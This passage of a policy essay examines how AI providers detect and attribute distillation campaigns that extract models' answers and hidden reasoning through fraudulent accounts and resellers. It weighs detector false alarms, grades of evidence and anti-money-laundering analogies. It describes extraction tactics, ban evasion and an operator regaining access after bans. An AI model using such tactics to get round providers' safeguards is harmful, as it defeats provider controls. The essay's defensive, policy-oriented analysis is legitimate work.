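The methods BIS tested were less encouraging. Its researchers first tried to run the whole analysis on encrypted payments, using homomorphic encryption, but gave up because the encrypted data were too large. They then encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the rest, which can make detectors less accurate. They also tried federated learning, in which each bank trains a shared detector on its own data and passes on only the changes to the detector. This keeps the payments private but is worse at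 finding schemes that cross several banks, and finding those schemes was the main reason for cooperating. An AI company's text logs are far larger than payment records, so matching short lists of identifiers is probably the realistic first step.

Providers that share flags can also spread errors. BIS notes that fear of penalties already leads banks to report too much and to drop customers they consider risky. Weber and colleagues argue that this caution falls hardest on poor people, immigrants and refugees, whose small accounts are not worth the risk to a bank. If one AI provider wrongly flagged a university in a country with many transfer stations and three others acted on the flag, the university would lose access to four companies' models because of one mistake. Providers should therefore share the evidence behind a flag, and each recipient should check it against its own records.

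The Sherman Act forbids agreements, including those between rivals, that unreasonably restrain trade. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow AI development. The claim rests largely on the companies' own public remarks about cooperation. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged harm fell on paying subscribers. The suit is not about distillation, but it will probably make company lawyers more nervous about any joint activity.

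Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. In 2014, the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. They distinguished it from sharing prices or business plans.

Resellers fall close to that line. Transfer stations undercut official prices by 70% or more, so a joint decision by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to cut them off could look like an agreement among competitors to protect their prices. The companies would face less legal risk if they exchanged technical indicators and evidence of extraction, left out prices and sales figures, and decided separately which accounts to close. Similarly, under Section 314(b), a bank that receives a warning still makes its own decision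 about the customer. But the law also protects banks from lawsuits when they share information, and SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't specify what legal protection AI companies would need.

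## From an alert to a finding

A provider that tests all its traffic for extraction will get mostly false alarms, even from a good test, because extraction is rare. Suppose it tests one million traffic windows, and extraction makes up 10% of the traffic in 100 of them. In the experiments in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, the MMD test detected 93.7% of such windows and flagged 0.3% of windows without extraction. At those rates, the test would raise about 94 true alarms and 3,000 false ones, so about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

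An alarm is about 312 times as likely for a window with extraction as for one without it (93.7/0.3), but that only raises the odds of extraction from 1:9,999 to about 1:32.

The 0.3% figure is uncertain because it comes from about six false alarms in the 2,100 innocent windows the researchers tested. If the true rate were 0.6%, the provider would get 6,000 false alarms, and 1.5% of all alarms would be right. At the 11.6% that Khilar measured on real chatbot traffic, the provider would get about 116,000 false alarms.

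Reviewing even 3,100 alarms would take one person about six months at 20 minutes each. The provider could start with the most extreme windows, since the test can also estimate how often ordinary traffic would score as high. But the researchers made only 1,000 comparisons of ordinary batches, too few to distinguish a score that occurs once in a thousand windows from one that occurs once in a million. A provider with a million windows would need many more comparisons to rank its alarms this way.

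### When a second alarm adds nothing

The provider could wait for a second alarm on the same source of traffic before it investigates. If the errors are independent, two tests in a row would flag 88 of the 100 extraction windows (0.937²) and 9 of the 999,900 innocent ones (0.003²). About 91% of the double alarms would be correct, and the provider would miss only six more extraction windows than it would with a single alarm.

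The errors won't be independent if some resellers' honest traffic is always unusual. Suppose 2,000 of the innocent windows come from resellers that specialise in programming, and the test flags them every time. The other innocent windows raise an alarm 0.1% of the time, which adds about 1,000 false alarms and gives the same total of 3,000. The second test removes all but one of those 1,000 but flags all 2,000 windows from the specialist resellers, so only about 4% of the double alarms are right.

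A second alarm is therefore useful only if the innocent explanation for the first would not also explain the second. A preference for programming among a reseller's customers would explain why the reseller fails the MMD test every week, but not why hundreds of its accounts submit references to reasoning that Claude withheld from other accounts.

### How many bank alerts are false

Banks also investigate many alerts that turn out to be false. Weber and colleagues write that more than 90% of alerts are usually false, but they did not measure any bank's alerts.

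The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. In the previous year, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports with the US Treasury, or one report for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports.

Neither 4% figure shows what share of alerts were right. One report can combine several alerts, and a report records only a suspicion. Police may also use a report without contacting the bank. The institute campaigns for lighter reporting rules, so it has an interest in showing that much of this work is wasted. Still, an AI provider whose alarms were right 3% of the time would probably not be unusual by banking standards. Banks cope by employing many reviewers and dismissing most alerts quickly.

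### Reviewing an alarm

The reviewer should first rule out innocent uses, which is often quick. A contract may allow the customer to train on the answers, or the requests may match a public benchmark and stop when it ends. Suppose these checks dismiss 2,700 of the 3,000 false alarms and four of the 94 true ones. The reviewer then has 390 cases left, of which 90 (23%) involve extraction.

The next step is to combine evidence from accounts, timing and content. Suppose a fixed instruction to write out all reasoning is 50 times as common in extraction traffic as in innocent traffic. If that ratio held in the remaining cases, finding the instruction would raise the odds of extraction from 0.3 to 15, a probability of 94%. But the innocent cases that remain after the first step are those that look most like extraction, and many may contain such an instruction. If the ratio in the remaining cases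 is only 10, the probability is 75%. The provider should estimate these ratios from cases that reached the same stage of review.

If the provider has no text because of a zero data retention contract, it may still be able to show that the accounts belong together, but it will usually have little evidence of what they were collecting.

The provider can then check whether the suspected traffic moves to a new model when it is released, as MiniMax's did. Such a shift is stronger evidence if the provider lists the suspected accounts before the release and compares them with honest customers who do similar work. If half of the suspected traffic moves on the first day, but so does 40% of other coding traffic, the check adds almost no evidence.

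Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A provider that finds a campaign this early can record which abilities it expects the new model to gain, then test the model after its launch. A prediction that proves correct is better evidence than a resemblance noticed later, though other training could produce the same improvement.

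A test purchase can help connect accounts to a particular reseller. Wu and colleagues used resellers' services to check which models they delivered, and researchers studying fake followers bought them for decoy accounts to find the accounts that sellers controlled. A provider could similarly submit a harmless, unique sentence through a reseller and search its own logs for the account that sent it. The search will fail if the reseller diverted the request to a cheaper model. A successful purchase identifies one account that the reseller used, but does not show whether the reseller's other customers are extractors. Anthropic does not mention test purchases in its descriptions of the campaigns.

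Other providers may have seen the same operator. Anthropic says industry partners observed the same actors and behaviour in some of its three February cases, but doesn't say which. A partner's agreement is most useful if the partner reaches its conclusion independently, so the provider should send the technical details without naming the suspected company. Otherwise, the partner may repeat the provider's guess, and the two firms will count one guess as two pieces of evidence.

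Finally, the reviewer should grade the provider's confidence. Anthropic calls its attributions "high confidence" but does not publish a definition. One workable rule is to call confidence low if an innocent explanation is still plausible, and moderate if two kinds of evidence with different causes support the same conclusion. High confidence would also require evidence that is hard to fake, and a second reviewer who has tried to defend the innocent explanation and failed.

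### Three findings that need different evidence

An accusation against a company usually combines three claims, and the provider should grade each one separately.

| Finding | Evidence that supports it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| These accounts are one pool | Payment details, coordinated timing, accounts that take over one another's work, test purchases | Whose requests the accounts carry |
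| This pool carries extraction | Bulk collection of reasoning, grading, replayed sessions, unusual query distributions | Which customer is responsible, and whether the pool's operator knows |
| This company is behind it | Request metadata that identifies staff, company infrastructure, internal code in requests, other providers' records | Who approved the work, and how much it improved the company's model |

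Suppose a provider is 95% sure that the accounts form one pool. If they do, the provider is 90% sure that the pool is used for extraction, and if it is, 80% sure which company is responsible. The chance that the whole accusation is right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. The provider could reasonably act against the pool with much less doubt than it would have about naming the company.

A finding about the pool doesn't establish a finding about the company, because the proxy accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic's strongest published evidence about companies links requests to individual employees. In February, it said that request metadata pointed to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is much better evidence than a network address in Beijing. Employees could still be using the model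 for private projects, but that is less likely when the requests are part of a large, coordinated campaign.

The text of requests may reveal even more. According to Anthropic's September report, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to develop internal infrastructure. Such requests could easily contain company code, server names and details of the model in training. Anthropic may have learned from them that Alibaba had used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, since ordinary extraction requests would not show this. The report does not say whether it did.

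### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's published findings include dates, numbers of exchanges and the Claude models involved, and they describe several methods of recovering hidden reasoning. For some campaigns, they also include the number of accounts. In Zhipu's case, 273 fraudulent accounts took turns sending requests over ten days in June.

Anthropic has published far less of the evidence that connects these campaigns to companies. The same September report lists web domains, a network address and app package names for the operators of the fake dating apps, so that others can look for them, but it lists nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Outsiders also don't know how many other explanations Anthropic considered, or how often its earlier attributions proved wrong. There are good reasons to withhold some of this, because network details could help operators avoid detection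 and prompts could expose innocent customers. But readers then have to trust Anthropic on the most serious part of each accusation, which is the link to a company.

The published totals for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The nearly 29 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter cover April to June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*), while the 151 million in the September report cover May to July. The campaign may have grown rapidly after the letter, or Anthropic may have found more accounts and added their earlier traffic. Monthly totals would settle the question without revealing anything about detection methods.

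Public documents show that Chinese developers train models on American models' answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

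These papers make Anthropic's account of Alibaba more believable, but they don't corroborate it. They describe open research with OpenAI's models, while Anthropic alleges a covert campaign against Claude through false accounts. The review also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models.

A Chinese investigation could provide a more direct check. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is examining Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek and Moonshot sent users' sensitive data to Claude. Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), which relays Western reporting, adds that officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff.

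The regulator can demand server records that would show whether DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded their customers' requests. But it is concerned that Chinese military, police and company data may have reached an American firm. It has no obvious reason to find out whether the companies also trained on Claude's answers, and it may never publish what it finds. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) notes that Alibaba's larger campaign is not the focus. The investigation suggests that Chinese officials took the allegation seriously, but it doesn't confirm that the allegation is true.

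### Replies from the accused, and criticism from others

Alibaba has said little. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a June report in China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) say the company had not answered their request for comment by publication. It also did not respond to Reuters for the November review. Its silence is not evidence for or against the accusation.

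Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave a more specific reply to a different accuser, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation against Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Xian pointed out that Fable became public on July 1 and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

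Fable had also been available for three days in June before Anthropic withdrew it, so the gap was somewhat longer than Xian suggested. A laboratory can add copied answers late in training, without starting a new model. But Anthropic's September report strengthens Xian's objection to the claim about Fable. It says Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. The report does support a broader accusation against Moonshot, citing more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, and Xian's dates do not rebut that accusation.

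The Chinese government has mostly disputed the meaning of the accusations. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

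This is a reasonable objection to treating all distillation as theft. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for others to use, so training on those models' outputs differs from collecting answers through accounts with stolen cards. Neither statement addresses the accounts, payments or dates that Anthropic describes.

Outside experts have criticised both the lack of evidence and the importance American officials attach to distillation. Several experts Shen quotes called the accusation against Moonshot "political" or "reckless", and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. Their comments predate Anthropic's September report, which included more detail but still not the underlying evidence.

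An Bo, who heads an AI institute at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, disputes the NSA, CISA and FBI's claim that distillation is the core of Chinese companies' strategy (冯, 2026, *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责*). An says the claim doesn't match the public evidence, whether or not the companies used American models' outputs, and points to their progress in using fewer chips and more efficient designs. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, while an American official called it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed.

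These critics' point about importance is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether the exchanges took place. Other criticism is less independent. Chen and Zhang's main expert, Tian Feng, attributes Anthropic's allegations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

### Suspicious activity reports as a template

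US banks have a standard way to record a suspicion they cannot prove. A bank must generally file a suspicious activity report when it has reason to suspect that transactions of at least $5,000 involve criminal money, evade reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. It has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The bank sends the report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, and may not tell the customer about it.

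Most of the form would suit extraction with small changes.

| What a bank reports | What an AI provider could report |
|---|---|
| The suspect's name, address and identification, if known | The account pool, and the company only if separate evidence identifies it |
| The type of activity, its dates and the total amount | The signs of extraction, the first and last requests, and the number of exchanges |
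| The accounts, branches and payment methods involved | The accounts, access routes and models involved |
| A contact person and a description of the supporting documents | The same, including which text or fingerprints the provider has kept |
| A narrative that explains who did what, when, where and how, and why it is suspicious | The same, with the innocent uses that the reviewer ruled out and a confidence grade for each finding |

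The narrative is the most useful part to copy, because the reviewer has to explain the suspicion to someone who has never seen the case. "High score on the distribution test" would not be enough. In a good narrative, the reviewer might write that 400 accounts sent 38,000 requests in nine days, all with the same instruction to write out reasoning, and that none of the account holders responded when the provider asked about their work.

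Such a system can also produce many weak reports, because banks file them for fear of penalties. In 2026, FinCEN proposed judging banks' programmes more by their results and less by their paperwork. AI providers that agreed to exchange reports could partly avoid this problem by tracking how many of those reports led another provider to find extraction.

The standard banks use, reason to suspect, suits private reports better than public accusations. It is enough for a bank because the report is confidential and investigators can check it against other banks' reports before anyone acts. AI providers have no comparable duty to report extraction and no single office that collects such reports. When Anthropic publicly names a company, no outsider has checked the claim, and the company may suffer immediately. A provider should therefore name a company publicly only when it has high confidence in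 all three findings, even if it shares weaker suspicions privately.

The banks' 30-day deadline would also be too long. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba a peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, an extractor could collect almost 90 million exchanges in 30 days. Banks must phone law enforcement immediately about crimes that need urgent attention, and file the full report later. An AI provider could send other providers the shared prompt and account details within a day, marked as unconfirmed, and add its findings about the operator when the review is complete.

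## Making intermediaries answer for their customers

When a provider finds extraction in a reseller's traffic, often only the reseller can identify the customer who sent it. Banks that handle payments for other banks likewise often depend on those banks to identify the customer. Financial rules therefore require the firm closest to the customer to know who the customer is, and firms further along the chain to check that it does.

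### Duties along a chain of banks

A correspondent bank holds an account for another bank, called the respondent, and makes payments for it. A bank in Estonia with no office in New York can send dollars for its customers through an account at an American bank. The American bank does not deal directly with those customers. If the Estonian bank lets a third bank use the account, the arrangement is called a nested relationship, and the American bank may not know that the third bank is using it.

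The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 13, a bank that opens a correspondent account for a bank in another country (the respondent) has to understand the respondent's business and reputation, assess its controls, get approval from senior managers, and settle which bank is responsible for what. If the respondent's customers can use the account directly, the correspondent bank must satisfy itself that the respondent has checked them and can supply information about them on request.

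FATF expects a correspondent bank to find out whether the respondent bank vets its customers properly, and to ask about particular payments that look wrong. The correspondent does not have to investigate every customer itself. A similar division of work would suit AI. OpenAI could not vet all of OpenRouter's 10 million users, but it could examine how OpenRouter vets them and ask about a few dozen of them.

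Recommendation 16 contains the travel rule, which requires every bank that handles a payment to pass on the names and account numbers of the payer and the recipient. In June 2025, FATF revised the rule to standardise the details that accompany cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros, and gave countries until the end of 2030 to apply the changes. The United States, by contrast, has backed away from tightening its own rule, which starts at $3,000. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has withdrawn a 2020 proposal that would have lowered the threshold to $250 for payments that cross the border and also covered cryptocurrency.

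Payment processors are another kind of intermediary. A processor collects card payments or direct debits for many merchants through one bank account, so its bank has to vet the processor and watch for signs of bad merchants, such as complaints. The rules for US direct debits set a limit of 0.5% on the share of a merchant's debits that account holders return as unauthorised. A provider could set a similar limit on the share of a reseller's traffic that it confirms as abuse. It would have to find the abuse itself, though, because nobody complains when another customer's requests train a student model, as account holders do when a stranger takes their money.

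### From failure to penalty

The Danske Bank case shows how these duties work when an intermediary lies. From 2007, Danske, Denmark's largest bank, owned a branch in Estonia that served many customers from Russia and other countries. According to US prosecutors, the branch's employees helped these customers hide who owned their money, and the branch moved about $160 billion for them through American banks. By early 2014, Danske knew from auditors, regulators and a whistleblower that the branch's controls were failing. When American banks asked about those controls, Danske misled them to keep its accounts open. In December 2022, it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

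In 2020, New York's financial regulator fined Deutsche Bank, one of the correspondent banks, $150 million for several failures, including its handling of payments for Danske's Estonian branch.

Danske's crime was deceiving the American banks about its customers and controls. Similarly, a provider that asks a reseller specific questions in a signed contract can enforce that contract if the answers prove false. But a slow penalty can deter only a firm that expects to still be in business when it comes. Danske pleaded guilty almost nine years after it knew of the problem, while Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days.

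The United States can also cut a foreign bank off from American banks. Section 311 of the PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury declare a bank a "primary money laundering concern". In February 2026, FinCEN proposed using this power against MBaer, a Swiss merchant bank that it accused of helping Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan clients launder money. Under the proposal, according to the law firm blog Money Laundering News, American banks could no longer hold accounts for MBaer. They would also have to tell the other foreign banks that hold accounts with them not to give MBaer access to those accounts, and take reasonable steps to detect any such access. This second duty addresses nested relationships, since a bank that loses its own account could otherwise use another bank's.

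When the Treasury acted against the cryptocurrency exchange Bitzlato, a senior Treasury official said the department had taken such a step only "a handful of times", according to Blockworks' *Bitzlato May Make Crypto Scoff, but Law Enforcement Thinks Otherwise*.

### What exists for APIs

| Duty in finance | Counterpart for an API | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence on a respondent bank | Vetting a reseller's owners, customers and controls | For authorised platforms, through private contracts; anyone else can open an ordinary account and resell from it |
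| Payer and recipient details that travel with a payment | A customer identifier in every request | As an optional field |
| Limits on a merchant's disputed payments | A limit on confirmed abuse in a reseller's traffic | Not as a public standard |
| Extra checks on a suspicious customer | An identity check when an account shows signs of resale | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Official power to demand a foreign bank's records | A right to audit a reseller | Only if the contract includes one |
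| Cutting off a bank, including through other banks | Suspending a platform and refusing its traffic by other routes | A provider can close the accounts it finds, but no authority can require every provider to do so |

By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted an optional identifier for the end user in API requests. Both advised developers to send a code, such as a hash, instead of a name or email address. The field lets a provider act against one user of an application without blocking the rest. However, an application or reseller can leave it empty or put the same value in every request, whereas banks must include the corresponding details of a payment.

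Anthropic's identity checks are closer to what banks do. Signs of resale can trigger a check, and Anthropic says it bans accounts that fail. But the resale trade can supply false identities, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that parts of it exploit people who provide biometric data. A check months after sign-up is probably harder to pass than one at the start, because the account merchant has to find the same person again after selling the account.

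Identity checks at sign-up would not stop someone who steals a key from a real customer. In one hacking case, Anthropic found that an attacker had used a company's stolen key for about three weeks. The company had presumably passed every check. Banks have the same problem with hijacked accounts, which is one reason they keep monitoring customers after vetting them.

Ownership is harder to verify than identity. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies from excluded countries such as China. Applying this rule to resellers requires knowing who owns them, and MiniMax's undisclosed shell company shows how easily an owner can hide. A government register of owners could help, but the United States has abandoned its attempt to keep one. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting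 who owns them. Sanneh (2026) writes in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that this ends a database banks had hoped to use for their own checks.

American banks must ask their corporate customers who owns them. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that under FinCEN's proposal, banks would no longer have to verify a company's owners each time it opened another account, but could collect extra information where they saw a risk. An AI provider could similarly check a reseller's owners once, then again after a change of control or a sign of trouble.

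Audit is the weakest of the counterparts. Under the PATRIOT Act, US officials can demand a foreign bank's records about its American correspondent account. If the foreign bank refuses, they can order the American bank to close the account within ten business days. The deadline matters because it makes a refusal a reason to act. A provider could write the same kind of term into a reseller contract, requiring the reseller to name the customer behind a flagged stream within a few days or lose access to the models that the stream used.

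Anthropic could realistically suspend a small reseller but not Amazon, which sells Claude to many other companies and is also a major investor in Anthropic. For a platform of that size, a provider needs a smaller sanction, such as withdrawing its newest model from one group of customers.

A provider can also enforce some rules through platforms without learning customers' identities. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one such rule, which covers direct accounts and accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. On several recent models, only the account that received a block of Claude's encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can send it back for Claude to read. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same Amazon or Google Cloud organisation, so those platforms must already make that relationship available in some form. The rule makes transcripts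 less useful to an extractor who moves them to a new account after a ban, but it doesn't separate an aggregator's customers if they all share one account.

### A contract that rewards better information

Resellers have a good reason to keep their customers' names from a provider, because the provider also sells directly and could take the customers away. In its contracts, the provider could ask for information less revealing than names and offer higher limits to resellers that disclose more. The tiers below are one way to do this.

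| Tier | What the intermediary supplies | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Its own identity, its owners and a description of its business | Older models, with a low limit on total traffic |
| Labelled | A stable label for each customer, kept through every layer of resale | Current models, with limits for each customer |
| Checked | Labels, verified identities for its largest customers, and a right of audit | Higher limits, and time to fix most problems before a suspension |
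| Named | The identity of a particular customer and its project, with that customer's consent | Permission for bulk work, including licensed distillation |

The higher limits are also justified because labels reduce the risk. Suppose a reseller has 2,000 customers who send an average of 500 exchanges a month, or one million in total. Without labels, any 10,000 of those could come from one extractor, so a provider that wanted to review every customer with 10,000 exchanges would have to treat the whole million as suspect. With accurate labels, it could review only the few customers who reached 10,000.

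The contract should allow for licensed distillation because some customers have a legitimate need for it. CNAS notes that OpenAI and others offer distillation tools to their business customers. If honest developers can get permission, those who collect training data covertly will find it harder to explain this as ordinary business.

A reseller can make a stable label for each customer by combining its own customer number with a secret key and hashing the result. The provider sees the same label every month but cannot work out the customer number. If the reseller uses a different key for each provider, two providers cannot match their customers by comparing labels. This protects privacy but also keeps them from noticing that one customer has divided a campaign between them. When they have evidence of a shared campaign, they could ask the reseller to make the match.

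The labels are only as reliable as the reseller's checks. Even an honest reseller could give 20 labels to one extractor that opened 20 accounts, and a dishonest reseller could invent labels. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 labels are false and the provider audits 60 at random, asking the reseller to show that each belongs to a real customer. The provider has about a 46% chance of finding at least one false label. If it audits 300, the chance is about 96%. It would need far fewer checks if it chose labels whose requests share a template.

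Nesting can also destroy customer labels. Sun and colleagues showed that one gateway could overwrite another's labels. The travel rule requires a bank in the middle of a payment to pass on the details it received, and reseller contracts would need the same requirement. The simplest method is for each reseller to add its own label after the existing ones, so that the provider receives a short chain of labels. If a reseller receives no labels from a firm it supplies, it could pass on only its own label for that firm, and the provider would treat the firm as one customer with one limit.

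### Zero data retention and privacy

The biology platform described earlier shows how a privacy contract can protect an intermediary that the provider would never have approved. The platform's zero data retention service hid the scientists' requests from Anthropic. Anthropic says the request its classifier blocked would normally have gone through the platform, which suggests investigators found the platform partly because this request took another route. The platform's developers had also used Claude through ordinary resale accounts, where Anthropic could see more of their work.

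Anthropic reports that the operator regained access within days of the May 2026 account bans and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic concludes from this and its other biology cases that safe access to advanced biological help requires evidence about the account and the institution, and at least basic data retention.

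That conclusion is reasonable for advanced biology, but it would be a poor general rule. Hospitals and law firms may need zero data retention to protect their patients and clients. Stored text can also reach people whom neither the customer nor the provider meant to see it. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of people with no connection to the case. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve.

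A provider could start by not letting resellers automatically pass zero data retention on to their customers. A hospital that signs a contract for its own staff would still get zero data retention, but a company that resells access would get it only for customers in the "Named" tier above. Under this rule, the biology platform's partners would have had to identify the platform to Anthropic or let Anthropic store its requests.

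Some monitoring is possible without storing any text. The maximum mean discrepancy test compares the average position of two sets of queries, and a provider can build up an average as requests arrive. For each request $y_i$, it computes a list of numbers $\phi(y_i)$, chosen so that multiplying two lists together entry by entry and adding the results approximates the kernel's similarity score. The difference from ordinary traffic is then roughly

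$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(y_i) - \bar{\phi}_b \right\rVert^2$$

where $\bar{\phi}_b$ is the same average for ordinary traffic. The provider adds each list to a running total and deletes both the list and the text. After 10,000 requests it holds a count and perhaps 2,000 numbers, from which nobody could reconstruct a typical prompt. It should still say in the contract that it does this, since some customers may object even to statistics.

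The drawback is that the provider has no text to read when an alarm goes off. The contract could solve this by letting the provider store a flagged customer's text for two weeks after an alarm. If the customer kept extracting, the stored text would supply the missing evidence. However, the trigger would have to be strict. If the test wrongly flagged 0.3% of windows and ran once a week, about 14% of innocent customers would have their text stored at least once a year, assuming independent errors. At the 11.6% false-alarm rate that Khilar measured on real traffic, almost all of them would. Requiring a second kind of evidence before storing text, such as a match with another account's template, would protect many of these customers.

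Providers still need to filter individual requests, because a single answer about a virus can be dangerous by itself and would not show up in a running average over thousands of requests. A provider can run this filter while the request is in memory and keep only the customer's label and a record that something was blocked.

Labels only partly protect customers' privacy. A prompt can contain its author's name, and a label that stays the same for years links everything that person asks. European law still treats such labels as personal data for the reseller, because the reseller can connect them to people. Changing each customer's label every year would limit the damage from a leak and still leave enough time to detect most campaigns.

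### The law as it stands

US law does not yet impose a general duty on AI providers or their resellers to identify API customers. The closest proposal is a customer identification rule for American cloud companies, which the Commerce Department put forward in January 2024. A cloud company would have had to verify the identity of its foreign customers and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same, or stop dealing with those resellers. This closely resembles correspondent banking. But the department had not finalised the rule when the Trump administration took office a year later. The rule also covered only services on which customers can run software they choose, so it would probably not have applied to a company that sold only a model's answers.

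The department has since regulated a different part of the cloud. On November 19, 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote use of advanced chips. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. That February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had described growing congressional interest in such limits.

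The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Networked data centres that work as one count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer over several sites. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is in one of these countries, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, so someone in the supply chain has to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

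The threshold measures computing power, so the rule is badly suited to extraction. A reasoning trace's value depends on the model that produced it, and a transfer station can collect millions of traces without renting any chips. The rule also formally removes an earlier export control on AI model weights.

In June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article also summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has great power over frontier AI but no coherent legal rules for using it. Better customer information would have allowed a narrower shutdown, but it would also have made it easier for the government to order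 one.

Congress is considering several bills but has enacted none. The most direct, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee without objection. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to enact it, arguing that it would allow more time to develop American models safely. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a separate bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on these attacks. The guidance would not bind resellers, but providers could copy its definitions into their contracts.

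The Taiwanese journalist 何映辰 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮*, reports two objections to the model theft bill. First, it relies on breaches of a provider's terms of service to decide what counts as theft. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a provider could in effect change what a federal sanction covers by editing them. Critics would prefer a definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. Second, the bill would create a public list of attackers without requiring enough evidence, and the government might rely on what AI companies told it. Critics want a public summary of the evidence for each name.

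Both objections are sound. The proposed definition would also suit resale better, because the reseller itself commits account fraud, while a customer it barely knows may be doing the extraction.

The government may not need a new law to act against resellers. Feldman and two co-authors argued in Lawfare in November 2026 that it already has the tools to pursue them. 何 reports that the White House considers existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate for large-scale extraction. These positions are compatible, because copying a model's answers may not clearly break any existing law, but a reseller that opens accounts with stolen cards and invented names has committed ordinary fraud.

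### How well the financial rules work

The best-known estimates suggest that this system achieves little, which AI companies should consider before copying it. In 2011, UNODC estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that flows through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In 2020, the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the rules have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances and calculated that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered.

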